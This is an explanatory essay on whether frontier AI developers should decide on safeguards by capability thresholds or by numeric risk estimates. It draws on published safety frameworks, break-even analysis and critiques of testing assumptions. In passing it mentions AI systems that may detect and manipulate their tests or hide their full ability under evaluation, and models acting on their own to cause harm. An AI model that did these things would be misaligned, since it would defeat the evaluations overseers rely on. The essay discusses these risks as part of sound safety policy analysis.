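# Capability Triggers or Numeric Risk Estimates: Deciding on AI Safeguards When Probabilities Are Unknown

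## Two ways to decide when an AI model needs more safeguards

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. These policies cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and deal mainly with very large harms, namely attacks with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI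 models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies.

A framework governs whether a company may begin or continue a large training run, let staff use a new model internally, or release it, and which safeguards must be in place at each of these points. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who may use the model, monitoring of what it does, and security against theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model; anyone who has them can run it).

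These safeguards cost money and delay work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its framework. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and it kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. A finding about the model's capabilities triggered these measures, so OpenAI did not first have to calculate how probable a catastrophic cyberattack had become.

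### One danger, written both ways

A capability trigger is a level of AI capability, fixed in advance, at which specific safeguards are required. Company policies usually call it a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses it when it can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have specified security controls in place, and must add specified protections against misuse before it releases the model.

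Developers check whether a model has reached that point by running capability evaluations, which test whether it can do tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. They don't have a novice build a weapon, so the test result is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they care about.

A developer can also describe the same danger with a numeric risk estimate, which gives the probability, or a range of probabilities, that a certain harm will occur, along with the size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that, by deploying a system, might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. Developers compare such an estimate with a risk threshold, which sets how likely and how severe a harm may be before they must add safeguards.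 In the biological case, the threshold might be that releasing the model must not raise the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than a thousand people by more than 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand.

Getting from a model to a figure of that kind takes a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the model's capability could lead to harm. A very simple one for this case has three quantities. Let *n* be the number of groups that attempt such an attack in a year and turn to the AI model for help, *b* the share of them that get past its safeguards, and *p₁* and *p₀* a group's chance of success with the model's help and without it. For small probabilities,

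extra yearly risk ≈ *n* × *b* × (*p₁* − *p₀*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that two groups try each year, one in ten gets past the safeguards, and the model's help raises the chance of success from 0.10% to 0.15%. The extra risk is 2 × 0.1 × 0.0005, or 0.0001, which equals the limit of one in ten thousand. If a more capable model raises the chance of success to 0.60% instead, the extra risk is ten times the limit, and the developer may release the model only with better safeguards. Safeguards that let through only one group in a hundred would bring the risk back down to the limit.

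In these terms, OpenAI's trigger for novices concerns only *p₁* − *p₀*. It does not include the number of would-be attackers or the strength of the safeguards. OpenAI judges the safeguards separately once a model crosses the threshold. Alongside the trigger, OpenAI describes the danger as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups, but it gives no figure for that likelihood. Developers who use capability triggers therefore have risk models too, since a risk model need not contain probabilities.

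A trigger can include a number without being a risk estimate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a trigger for the automation of AI research, and one way to cross it is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. That number describes capability and price. OpenAI also quantifies the harms it is guarding against, defining "severe" harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The severity half of a risk threshold is therefore already expressed in numbers, and the argument is mostly about the other half, probability.

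Regulators sometimes use a third measure, the amount of computation used to train the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. Koessler and colleagues treat training computation as a first filter, which is easy to measure early but only loosely related to danger.

### Numeric limits in aviation and nuclear power

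Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years of continuous flight to reach a billion hours. Manufacturers can't confirm such a figure by watching aircraft fly, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the ways failures can combine. This number also depends on a risk model, but people can test the pieces of that model on the ground and compare them with a long service record.

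British nuclear plants are subject to two limits on the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". In the hundredfold range between them, British practice requires the operator to push the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. The operator then has to argue about costs and benefits, so even a regime with firm numbers leaves a good deal to judgment.

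Companies in both industries estimate the risk, compare it with the limit, add safety measures if the estimate is too high, and estimate again. AI developers follow a similar process but use test results instead of probabilities. Whether they could switch to probabilities depends on how much anyone can know about the odds.

### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people know the odds, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from the record of many similar cases. In one of his examples, some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so the producer can count the loss as an ordinary cost. He used "uncertainty" for cases so unlike others that there is no group of similar cases from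 which to take a frequency. People still form opinions about how likely things are in these cases, and act on them, but they have nothing to check those opinions against.

Deep uncertainty is broader than uncertainty in Knight's sense, in which a person does not know the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, set out the idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a founding work on robust decisions. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of how outcomes arise, or how to value those outcomes.

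Much of the risk from frontier AI fits this description. Past incidents are few, and for some harms this follows from how developers choose what to track. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category" only if, among other things, the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same form, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Such a harm has no history from which to estimate its frequency, and OpenAI says that strong safeguards may be needed against harms that have never occurred.

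Unlike metal fatigue in an aircraft wing, attackers also adapt, looking for weaknesses the developer has missed. In the formula above, *b* is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. A value measured this year may be wrong next month, once someone has found and shared a way round the filters. Anthropic says it offers no guarantee on biological misuse because it faces "continually adaptive attackers".

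The technology also changes quickly, so an estimate of *p₁* for one model is of little use for its successor, which may arrive within months. Anthropic adds that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate the tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves some safeguards undecided until a model reaches the relevant level, because the company cannot always anticipate what a model beyond the current frontier will need. People's values also differ, so they disagree about how much extra danger to accept for a given amount of medical research and who should bear that danger.

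The uncertainty is greater for some risks than for others. Ordinary cybercrime leaves victims, losses and police records, so analysts at least have a baseline for estimating how much AI has increased it. They have almost no baseline for mass-casualty biological attacks by amateurs.

### Where developers and the EU draw the line in late 2026

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and the leading developers chose capabilities. OpenAI applied version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, to Astra, and has said it will revise the framework. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, sets "critical capability levels" by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to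 follow them. It also sets lower "tracked" levels, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against both. Anthropic's version 3.4, from July 2026, has one trigger for models that can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A higher trigger applies to models that could replace the few world-leading specialists able to develop new weapons. Since Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, the most demanding safeguards in its table have been recommendations for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow them alone.

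Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act, define tiers of systemic risk by capability and may add risk estimates. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and a Californian law. Its biological tiers repeat the wording of the *Preparedness Framework* almost exactly. OpenAI states in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it also estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but the tiers contain no probabilities.

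These documents still address likelihood, usually in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive and undetected tendency towards unintended goals. Developers who act on capabilities are therefore also making judgments about probability.

### What the two sides disagree about

People disagree about whether a capability trigger or a numeric risk estimate should decide when more safeguards are due if nobody can know the probabilities. The two can be combined, and Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set the triggers. But a developer still has to know which to follow if the two conflict, for example when a model has crossed its trigger but the estimated risk is tiny, or when the estimate is alarming but the model has not reached the trigger.

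Most of the argument depends on four points. One is a question in decision theory about whether it is reasonable to choose without probabilities, or whether anyone who picks a trigger has in effect assumed some and would do better to write them down. Another is motivated estimation, which means shading a number or a test result, knowingly or not, towards the answer that suits the person producing it. A company with a finished model and impatient customers has a motive to shade either, so it matters which is easier to shade and which leaves more evidence of the shading.

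Defenders of triggers also argue that testers can observe a model completing a task but can't observe a probability. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the tested task resembles the dangerous one, and on whether the model shows its full ability under test. Any rule will sometimes set the threshold for safeguards in the wrong place, so outsiders need a way to discover the mistake and get it changed. A stated probability gives them something definite to dispute, though if the harm has never happened, it may be a long time before events show who was right.

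## The case for acting on observable capabilities

In 2023, some people in AI policy wanted an immediate halt to the development of more powerful models, while others thought it was far too early to worry about catastrophes. That September, METR (then called ARC Evals) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an attempt at a policy both groups could accept. Each developer would state how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying models, or stop making them more capable, until those protections improved.

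METR wanted each policy to name the dangerous capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed to contain them, and the tests that would give early warning. The developer would also have to say how it would respond if a model passed a limit before those protections were ready, which might mean a pause, and how outsiders could check that it had followed the policy. For example, METR considered a model that could guide terrorists through laboratory protocols. Before building such a model, the developer would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from getting the weights. Before letting anyone use it, including its own staff, the developer would need restrictions that reliably stopped the model from helping with weapons.

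Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea and joined Anthropic in January 2025. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, states it more generally: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If they aren't in place, the developer delays. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with many others, recommended such commitments in the journal *Science* the same year.

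Karnofsky calls capability X a "tripwire", another name for a capability trigger. In his worked example, a model crosses it when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Karnofsky suggests more than 10% as a substantial chance. That figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds with the model's help (*p₁* in the formula for biological attacks), not the chance that an attack will happen.

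### The argument in four premises

The defence that METR, Karnofsky and others have built up comes to four premises, each with its own inference.

| Premise | What defenders infer from it | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented AI catastrophe well enough to decide by it. | Developers need some other signal to act on. | Choosing a rule when the probabilities are unknown |
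| 2. Testers, including outsiders, can find out now what a model can do. | Capability can serve as that signal. | Whether a capability trigger can be observed and checked |
| 3. A condition fixed in advance leaves less room for argument when money is at stake. | Developers should write down the capability and the safeguards before they have a model to sell. | Whether estimates or triggers are easier to bend |
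| 4. People who disagree about the probability can still agree on the condition. | Companies and governments can adopt the rule now, without first settling how dangerous AI is. | Whether a judgment built into a trigger can be found and corrected |

The argument depends most heavily on the claims that developers can't estimate the risk well and that tests reveal what models can do. Developers would have little reason to use a proxy for the risk if they could estimate it well, and they would add safeguards at the wrong time if tests didn't reveal models' capabilities. The claims about money and agreement are reasons to fix the trigger early and in public, but a developer could still use triggers if both claims turned out to be weak.

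### Estimates too rough to decide by

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, describes risk thresholds as the type most directly linked to effects on society. The Forum considers them hard to use now because AI developers lack the long record that aviation has and struggle to model how an AI system and the society using it will affect each other. This case for acting on capabilities therefore depends on the current difficulty of estimating risk. The Forum expects numeric limits to offer a more direct basis for decisions if reliable methods of estimation appear.

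Defenders of triggers can accept that people can produce a risk estimate and still object that the range around it is too wide. If each of the three quantities in the formula for biological attacks could be three times too high or three times too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. With an estimate of one in 10,000 a year, the true risk could then be anywhere from about one in 270,000 to one in 370. If the limit were also one in 10,000, a developer could use that range to justify either releasing the model or holding it back.

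Anthropic's experience gives some support to acting on observable capabilities. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reports that more than nine months later, despite work that included a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If its policy had required such evidence, the company would have gone without the stricter protections all that time. A numeric rule that acted on the top of the estimated risk range might also have triggered them, so the example is mainly evidence against waiting for proof of high risk, and only weaker evidence against using numeric estimates.

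Once defenders set the probability aside, they need another way to choose safeguards. Decision theorists have developed some, such as minimizing the largest possible regret or looking for a robust choice. Some safeguards also seem worthwhile on many accounts of the danger. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the example of strong security for model weights, which would help against several known threats and plausibly against some that nobody has thought of yet.

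Another reason to act on observable capabilities is that thorough research on every part of a safety framework might take years, and dangerous capabilities could arrive first. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points out that AI companies don't wait for a full cost-benefit analysis before they build larger models, and concludes that they shouldn't wait for one before they commit to safeguards either.

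### What testers can find out now

If two teams disagree about whether a model can guide an amateur through a laboratory procedure, they can give an amateur the model and watch. They have no comparable way to settle a disagreement about the yearly chance of a biological attack. The Frontier Model Forum makes the more modest claim that capabilities are currently easier to measure than risks.

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal experiment and then more practical tests. In the ideal experiment, determined people without expertise would get basic equipment and the model and try to make and release a weapon, while a control group tried without the model. Nobody could run this safely, but testers can approximate it by having volunteers carry out the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread among humans. They can also have a human expert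 stand in for a future model and answer novices' questions over a chat service. The transcripts show where expert help matters most, and testers can turn them into quicker automated tests. In the easiest tests, which were also the most common when Karnofsky wrote, testers just ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

Tests that are easy to run are useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. A model that could coach an amateur through every step of making a weapon should also be able to answer easier questions on the subject, so a model that fails them is probably a long way from the trigger. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model has reached the trigger. Developers therefore need harder tests as models improve, and Karnofsky proposes designing them around "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one of these, the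 model would have to take an amateur through an entire safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon.

A model that passed the tests for a dangerous capability might still be unable to cause harm in the real world, where conditions differ, but testers would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. The developer can do this without estimating the yearly risk.

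Outsiders can do much of this work if the developer gives them access. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test models, and by 2024 the British institute had shown how easily people could get round the models' refusals. Defenders accept that a model may perform better with other prompts or tools than it did under test, so Karnofsky wants testers to make a serious effort to get its best performance. Because most tests are easier than the dangerous task itself, he also suggests leaving a buffer by adding safeguards when a model comes near the trigger.

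### What it costs to fix a condition in advance

Lawmakers face a similar choice about when to settle the details of a law. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers decide before people act, and a standard as one whose content a court or official decides afterwards. For example, a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard.

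Rules usually take more work to write, because lawmakers must study the roads and choose a number before anyone has broken the law. Standards take more work to obey and apply, because each driver has to guess what a court would consider excessive and the court has to work out the answer in each case. A rule therefore becomes more attractive the more often the same question comes up, since lawmakers do the study once and everyone uses the result. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires when they can easily find out what that is.

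A capability trigger is a rule in this sense, while a duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model would be the corresponding standard. A risk threshold has features of both. Its limit is known in advance, but much of the work comes when someone applies it, because the developer has to build a risk model to learn whether a new AI model exceeds the limit.

Good triggers also take a lot of work to write. Karnofsky observes that companies gave little explanation in their early policies of how they had chosen the thresholds. But a developer can reuse a trigger for later models, and other companies can copy it. Whether this justifies the work of writing it depends on how long the trigger stays valid, which is harder to predict for an AI trigger than for a speed limit.

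Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule in advance if they are willing to devote the resources to it, so rules don't have to be crude, though people often complain that they catch harmless conduct and miss dangerous conduct. Karnofsky's weapons example has some of this detail, since it specifies the attacker's education, money and time.

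A developer that knows the condition can also prepare for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credits Anthropic's framework with making its models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help, on chemical and biological weapons. The company's researchers prioritized new filters because of the framework. Other teams then had to build the filters into its products, keep them cheap to run, and deal with customers the filters blocked by mistake. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached this level of protection without something very like the framework, though he is unsure that it was worth the effort. He had helped to run the framework, so this is an insider's judgment, and no outsider can see what Anthropic would have done without it.

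Kaplow's comparison concerns the cost of making decisions, and it holds even if everyone is honest. Defenders need a further step to get from there to the premise about money. A company that waits until it has built a model to decide what counts as too dangerous already knows what each answer will cost. It also knows more than any regulator about the price of the safeguards, and can exaggerate it. If the company published the condition a year earlier, it can still dispute whether the model meets that condition, but it can less easily dispute what the condition should have been.

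Karnofsky attributes this reasoning to many supporters of strict policies, who fear that flexible ones leave "more room for motivated reasoning". He calls the concern fair as far as it goes, but after working on Anthropic's framework, he now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed.

### Agreeing on the condition and not on the odds

METR called its policies "desirable under both high and low estimates of risk". Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect these policies to bring in strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models are decades away will expect the policies to require little more than testing. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky likewise writes that adopting if-then commitments "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent".

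A little algebra shows which disagreements this gets round. Let *q* be the probability that a model reaches the dangerous capability in some period, and *r* the probability of a catastrophe if one does and nobody adds safeguards. Let *D* be the damage from the catastrophe and *C* the cost of safeguards that would prevent it. The developer pays for the safeguards only if the capability arrives, so the expected cost is *qC* and the expected benefit is *qrD*. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the commitment is worthwhile when

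*qrD* > *qC*, or *r* > *C*/*D*.

Whether to make the commitment does not depend on *q*, the probability that the capability arrives. Much of the public dispute over AI timelines is about *q*, but people who disagree completely about it can still want the same commitment.

They can disagree about *r* only up to a point and still accept the same commitment. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and the safeguards $1 billion (an invented figure), so that *C*/*D* is 1%. People who put *r* at 2% or 50% will accept the commitment, but someone who puts it at 0.1% will not. Agreement is easiest when the damage is enormous compared with the cost of preventing it, and Karnofsky chooses his tripwires with that in mind. He looks for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. He also counts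 the lost benefits of delaying or restricting AI among the costs, which raises the value of *r* needed to justify a commitment.

Legal theory gives a principled reason to leave *r* unstated even when people could state it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Two councillors might vote for the same speed limit, one to prevent deaths and the other to save fuel, without having to agree on the reason. Sunstein sees such agreements as an important source of social stability and a way for people with different outlooks to show each other respect.

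For AI, this means that a group of companies or governments could agree that a model able to coach amateurs in making weapons needs certain safeguards, without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. If they had to agree on a probability first, the agreement would depend on the question that divides them most, and some would have to endorse a figure they believed to be wrong. Sunstein's account doesn't fit AI perfectly, because he was writing mainly about differences of principle, which may never be resolved, whereas the probability of a catastrophe is at least partly a question of fact on which evidence might bring people together. His point about stability therefore applies to AI better than his point about respect.

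Rival developers face the same problem of agreeing on a condition. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI companies to agree on the limits, with safeguards required before each step up. The condition is again a level of capability, but it concerns AI's general ability compared with people's rather than its ability at one dangerous task.

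### What the defence does not claim

Defenders of triggers distinguish capability from risk. The Frontier Model Forum calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk" and warns that developers who look only at capabilities may miss how people will use a system after its release. Karnofsky notes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the danger from a model that can explain how to make a pathogen depends partly on whether synthetic DNA companies would supply the materials. He also accepts that testers will probably never completely rule out a dangerous capability. He thinks if-then commitments suit dangers that people can prevent in advance but are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

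Neither METR nor Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would be enough. METR presented its policies as a first step, not a substitute for regulation. It also suggested an escape clause that would let a developer exceed its own limits if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

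Many people nevertheless read Anthropic's first framework as a firm promise to pause alone if necessary. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky holds the company responsible for that impression. He wanted the policies to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators might later require, and to build a shared understanding of the dangers. A substantial voluntary pause was never one of his core goals. He now thinks that METR, in its text on the escape clause, overestimated how much capability evaluations would reveal about risk. He also thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to avoid serious danger but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

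Defenders don't claim that capability triggers avoid probabilities altogether. Karnofsky expects "judgment calls about likelihood and risk tolerance" to play a large part in deciding which capabilities deserve a trigger. His own test of a "nontrivial likelihood" of a $100 billion catastrophe requires such a judgment. He considers it inherently difficult because it concerns a future world with technology that doesn't exist yet.

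## The case for stating the risk in numbers

Critics of capability triggers start from the judgment calls that Karnofsky describes. They argue that if a developer has to judge how likely a catastrophe is before it can choose a trigger, it should publish that judgment so that others can check it. Some want developers to publish an estimate of the total risk, and others want a list of assumptions. The most moderate would keep the triggers but have developers derive them from a stated limit on risk.

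### The probability implied by a trigger

A developer that adds safeguards accepts a certain cost in order to reduce an uncertain loss. Let *C* be the yearly cost of the safeguards, *H* the harm a catastrophe would do, and *p* the yearly probability of that catastrophe without them. Let *r* now be the share of the risk that the safeguards remove. (In the earlier calculation about if-then commitments, *r* was a probability, and the safeguards removed the whole risk.) The expected loss is *pH* without the safeguards and *C* + (1 − *r*)*pH* with them, counting their cost. They are worth having when

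*C* + (1 − *r*)*pH* < *pH*, or *p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*).

The value on the right is the break-even probability, *p∗*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards cost $10 million a year and remove 90% of the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe. In millions of dollars, *p∗* is 10 / (0.9 × 100,000), or one in 9,000. A developer that adds these safeguards only once its model reaches a certain capability is acting as if the yearly risk is above one in 9,000 at that point and below it for a slightly weaker model. So whoever sets the trigger has judged which side of *p∗* the risk is on, even if the policy contains no probability.

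This kind of judgment is easier to make than an estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in ten can't offer a useful estimate, but can still say that it is above one in 9,000. The US Office of Management and Budget recommends break-even analysis to agencies that can't put a dollar value on all the important effects of a rule, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018).

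The method is common in research on terrorism, where the probabilities are also unknown. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used the same formula to assess US defences against a repeat of the September 11 attacks. They considered a light barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open, which would cost $13.5 million a year for the whole US fleet. They found it worthwhile if at least one attack would succeed every 200 years without it. Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, would be worthwhile only if more than two attacks a year would succeed without them. On this evidence, a reader can reject the air marshals without knowing the exact probability of an attack, as long as it is clearly lower than that.

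The closest reply comes from legal scholarship, where Farber's *Breaking Bad?* (2014) answers Sunstein. Sunstein's account of agreement helps the defenders of triggers, but he is also a leading advocate of break-even analysis. Farber argues that officials use the method only when they are too uncertain to give a single estimate, and that they may then be no better at judging whether the risk is above or below a threshold. They tend to leave unlikely disasters out of the range they consider, as in the failures to foresee that terrorists might use airliners as weapons or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. The method's simplicity can also make officials too confident in what is still a guess.

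The threshold *p∗* can itself be hard to estimate. If the harm could be anything from $10 billion to $1 trillion, and the safeguards could cost anything from $5 million to $20 million a year, *p∗* could be anywhere from one in 180,000 to one in 450. A developer could estimate the risk at one in 9,000 and still not know whether the safeguards were worthwhile.

The derivation also assumes that the developer aims to minimize its expected loss. A developer that chose the option with the smallest possible regret would not need to compare *p* with *p∗*, so its trigger would not prove that it held any belief about the probability. Critics can still work out *p∗* for its trigger and ask whether the developer accepts what it implies. A company that leaves off a cheap safeguard might find it awkward to defend the claim that the risk is below one in 9,000.

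### Declaring the assumptions behind the tests

A developer that holds back safeguards because its model showed no dangerous capabilities in tests relies on those tests being right. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), list three assumptions the developer must make about existing models and seven about future ones. They do not consider the list complete. For future models, developers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

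| Models | What the developer assumes | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm | Perhaps for misuse by people. Much harder for a model acting on its own, which may notice routes that people miss |
| Existing | A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous task | Perhaps for misuse. Unclear how for a model acting on its own |
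| Existing | Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse, if testers get more access than users. Unclear how for a model acting on its own |
| Future | Testers have considered every relevant way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse. Not feasible for models acting on their own |
| Future | The test tasks are a good measure of precursor abilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
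| Future | A model can't gain the dangerous abilities without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Future | Testers have brought out the precursor abilities in full | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Future | Enough extra computing separates the precursors from the dangerous abilities for testers to notice in time | No, because nobody can predict the size of the gap, or whether there is one |
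| Future | Testers are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, especially if developers have to report honestly |
| Future | Testers can forecast future abilities accurately | Not yet, because they have no track record |

Small doubts about each assumption add up. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the seven assumptions about future models, and the assumptions were independent, it should be only about 70% sure that all seven held. The real figure would be higher if the assumptions tended to hold or fail together. But nobody outside the company can begin this calculation until the company publishes its list of assumptions.

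Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, leaving out anything that would alert attackers to new methods. Outside experts would review the defence. Development, and some releases, would stop if tests showed a high enough probability of danger, or if the developer's justifications were missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge it very probable that the assumptions held. This version of the case needs less arithmetic than break-even analysis, but its consequences could be much greater. Barnett and Thiergart believe developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly might have to halt work on high-risk systems now.

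Defenders of triggers can reply that a safety buffer protects against errors in the tests whether or not anyone has listed them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends such buffers. It suggests, for example, setting a trigger halfway to the level of a human expert if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. It calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds because evidence is scarce, but it also observes that capability triggers contain implicit judgments about how much risk to tolerate. This reply answers the demand for a halt better than the demand for a list, since whoever decides how large the buffer should be is also judging how wrong the tests might be.

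### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a broader criticism in 2025 in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a MIRI series whose contributors speak only for themselves. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none had a process for producing probabilities or stated how much risk the company would accept after adding safeguards. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee and prepared for those, which in the authors' view amounts to assuming that every danger left off the list is small enough to ignore.

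One of their examples is AI systems that are extremely good at persuading people. Anthropic recognized the danger in its framework but made no commitments about it, because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues don't accept poor understanding as a reason for leaving persuasion out of the commitments, though they would accept a well-supported claim that the chance of it causing a catastrophe was below a stated percentage.

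They want each company to estimate the total risk it is creating, how far its safeguards reduce that risk, and how often its tests miss a dangerous capability or raise a false alarm. They also want it to state the most risk it would accept and explain where the numbers came from. The numbers would be published partly so that people could challenge them. They argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different action from a 2% or 0.2% chance. They would even accept a bare estimate of 5% for catastrophes that arise in ways nobody has anticipated.

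The case for such rough numbers is stronger when a developer is deciding whether to build a model at all than when it is deciding on cheap safeguards. All three of those probabilities are far above one in 9,000, so they would lead to the same choice about the $10 million safeguards. But if stopping work on a model cost $2 billion and removed the whole risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, the break-even probability would be 2%, and the developer would need to know whether the risk was above or below that.

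All five companies' documents date from March 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced theirs. The complaint about missing numbers still largely applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a later version of OpenAI's framework a score of 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI got partial credit for defining severe harm, but it had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition.

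The most direct reply from defenders of capability triggers is that a number for unforeseen catastrophes has almost no evidence behind it. One careful team could estimate 5% and another 0.05%, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Readers might also mistake a published guess for a measurement. Publishing numbers would reopen the disagreement that triggers are meant to avoid. Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and they expect honest estimates to expose the companies as reckless.

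### Deriving triggers from a limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues take a middle position. A developer or, preferably, a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. The developer then builds risk models to find the capability at which an AI model would exceed that limit without more safeguards. This capability becomes the trigger, which the developer mainly relies on to make decisions.

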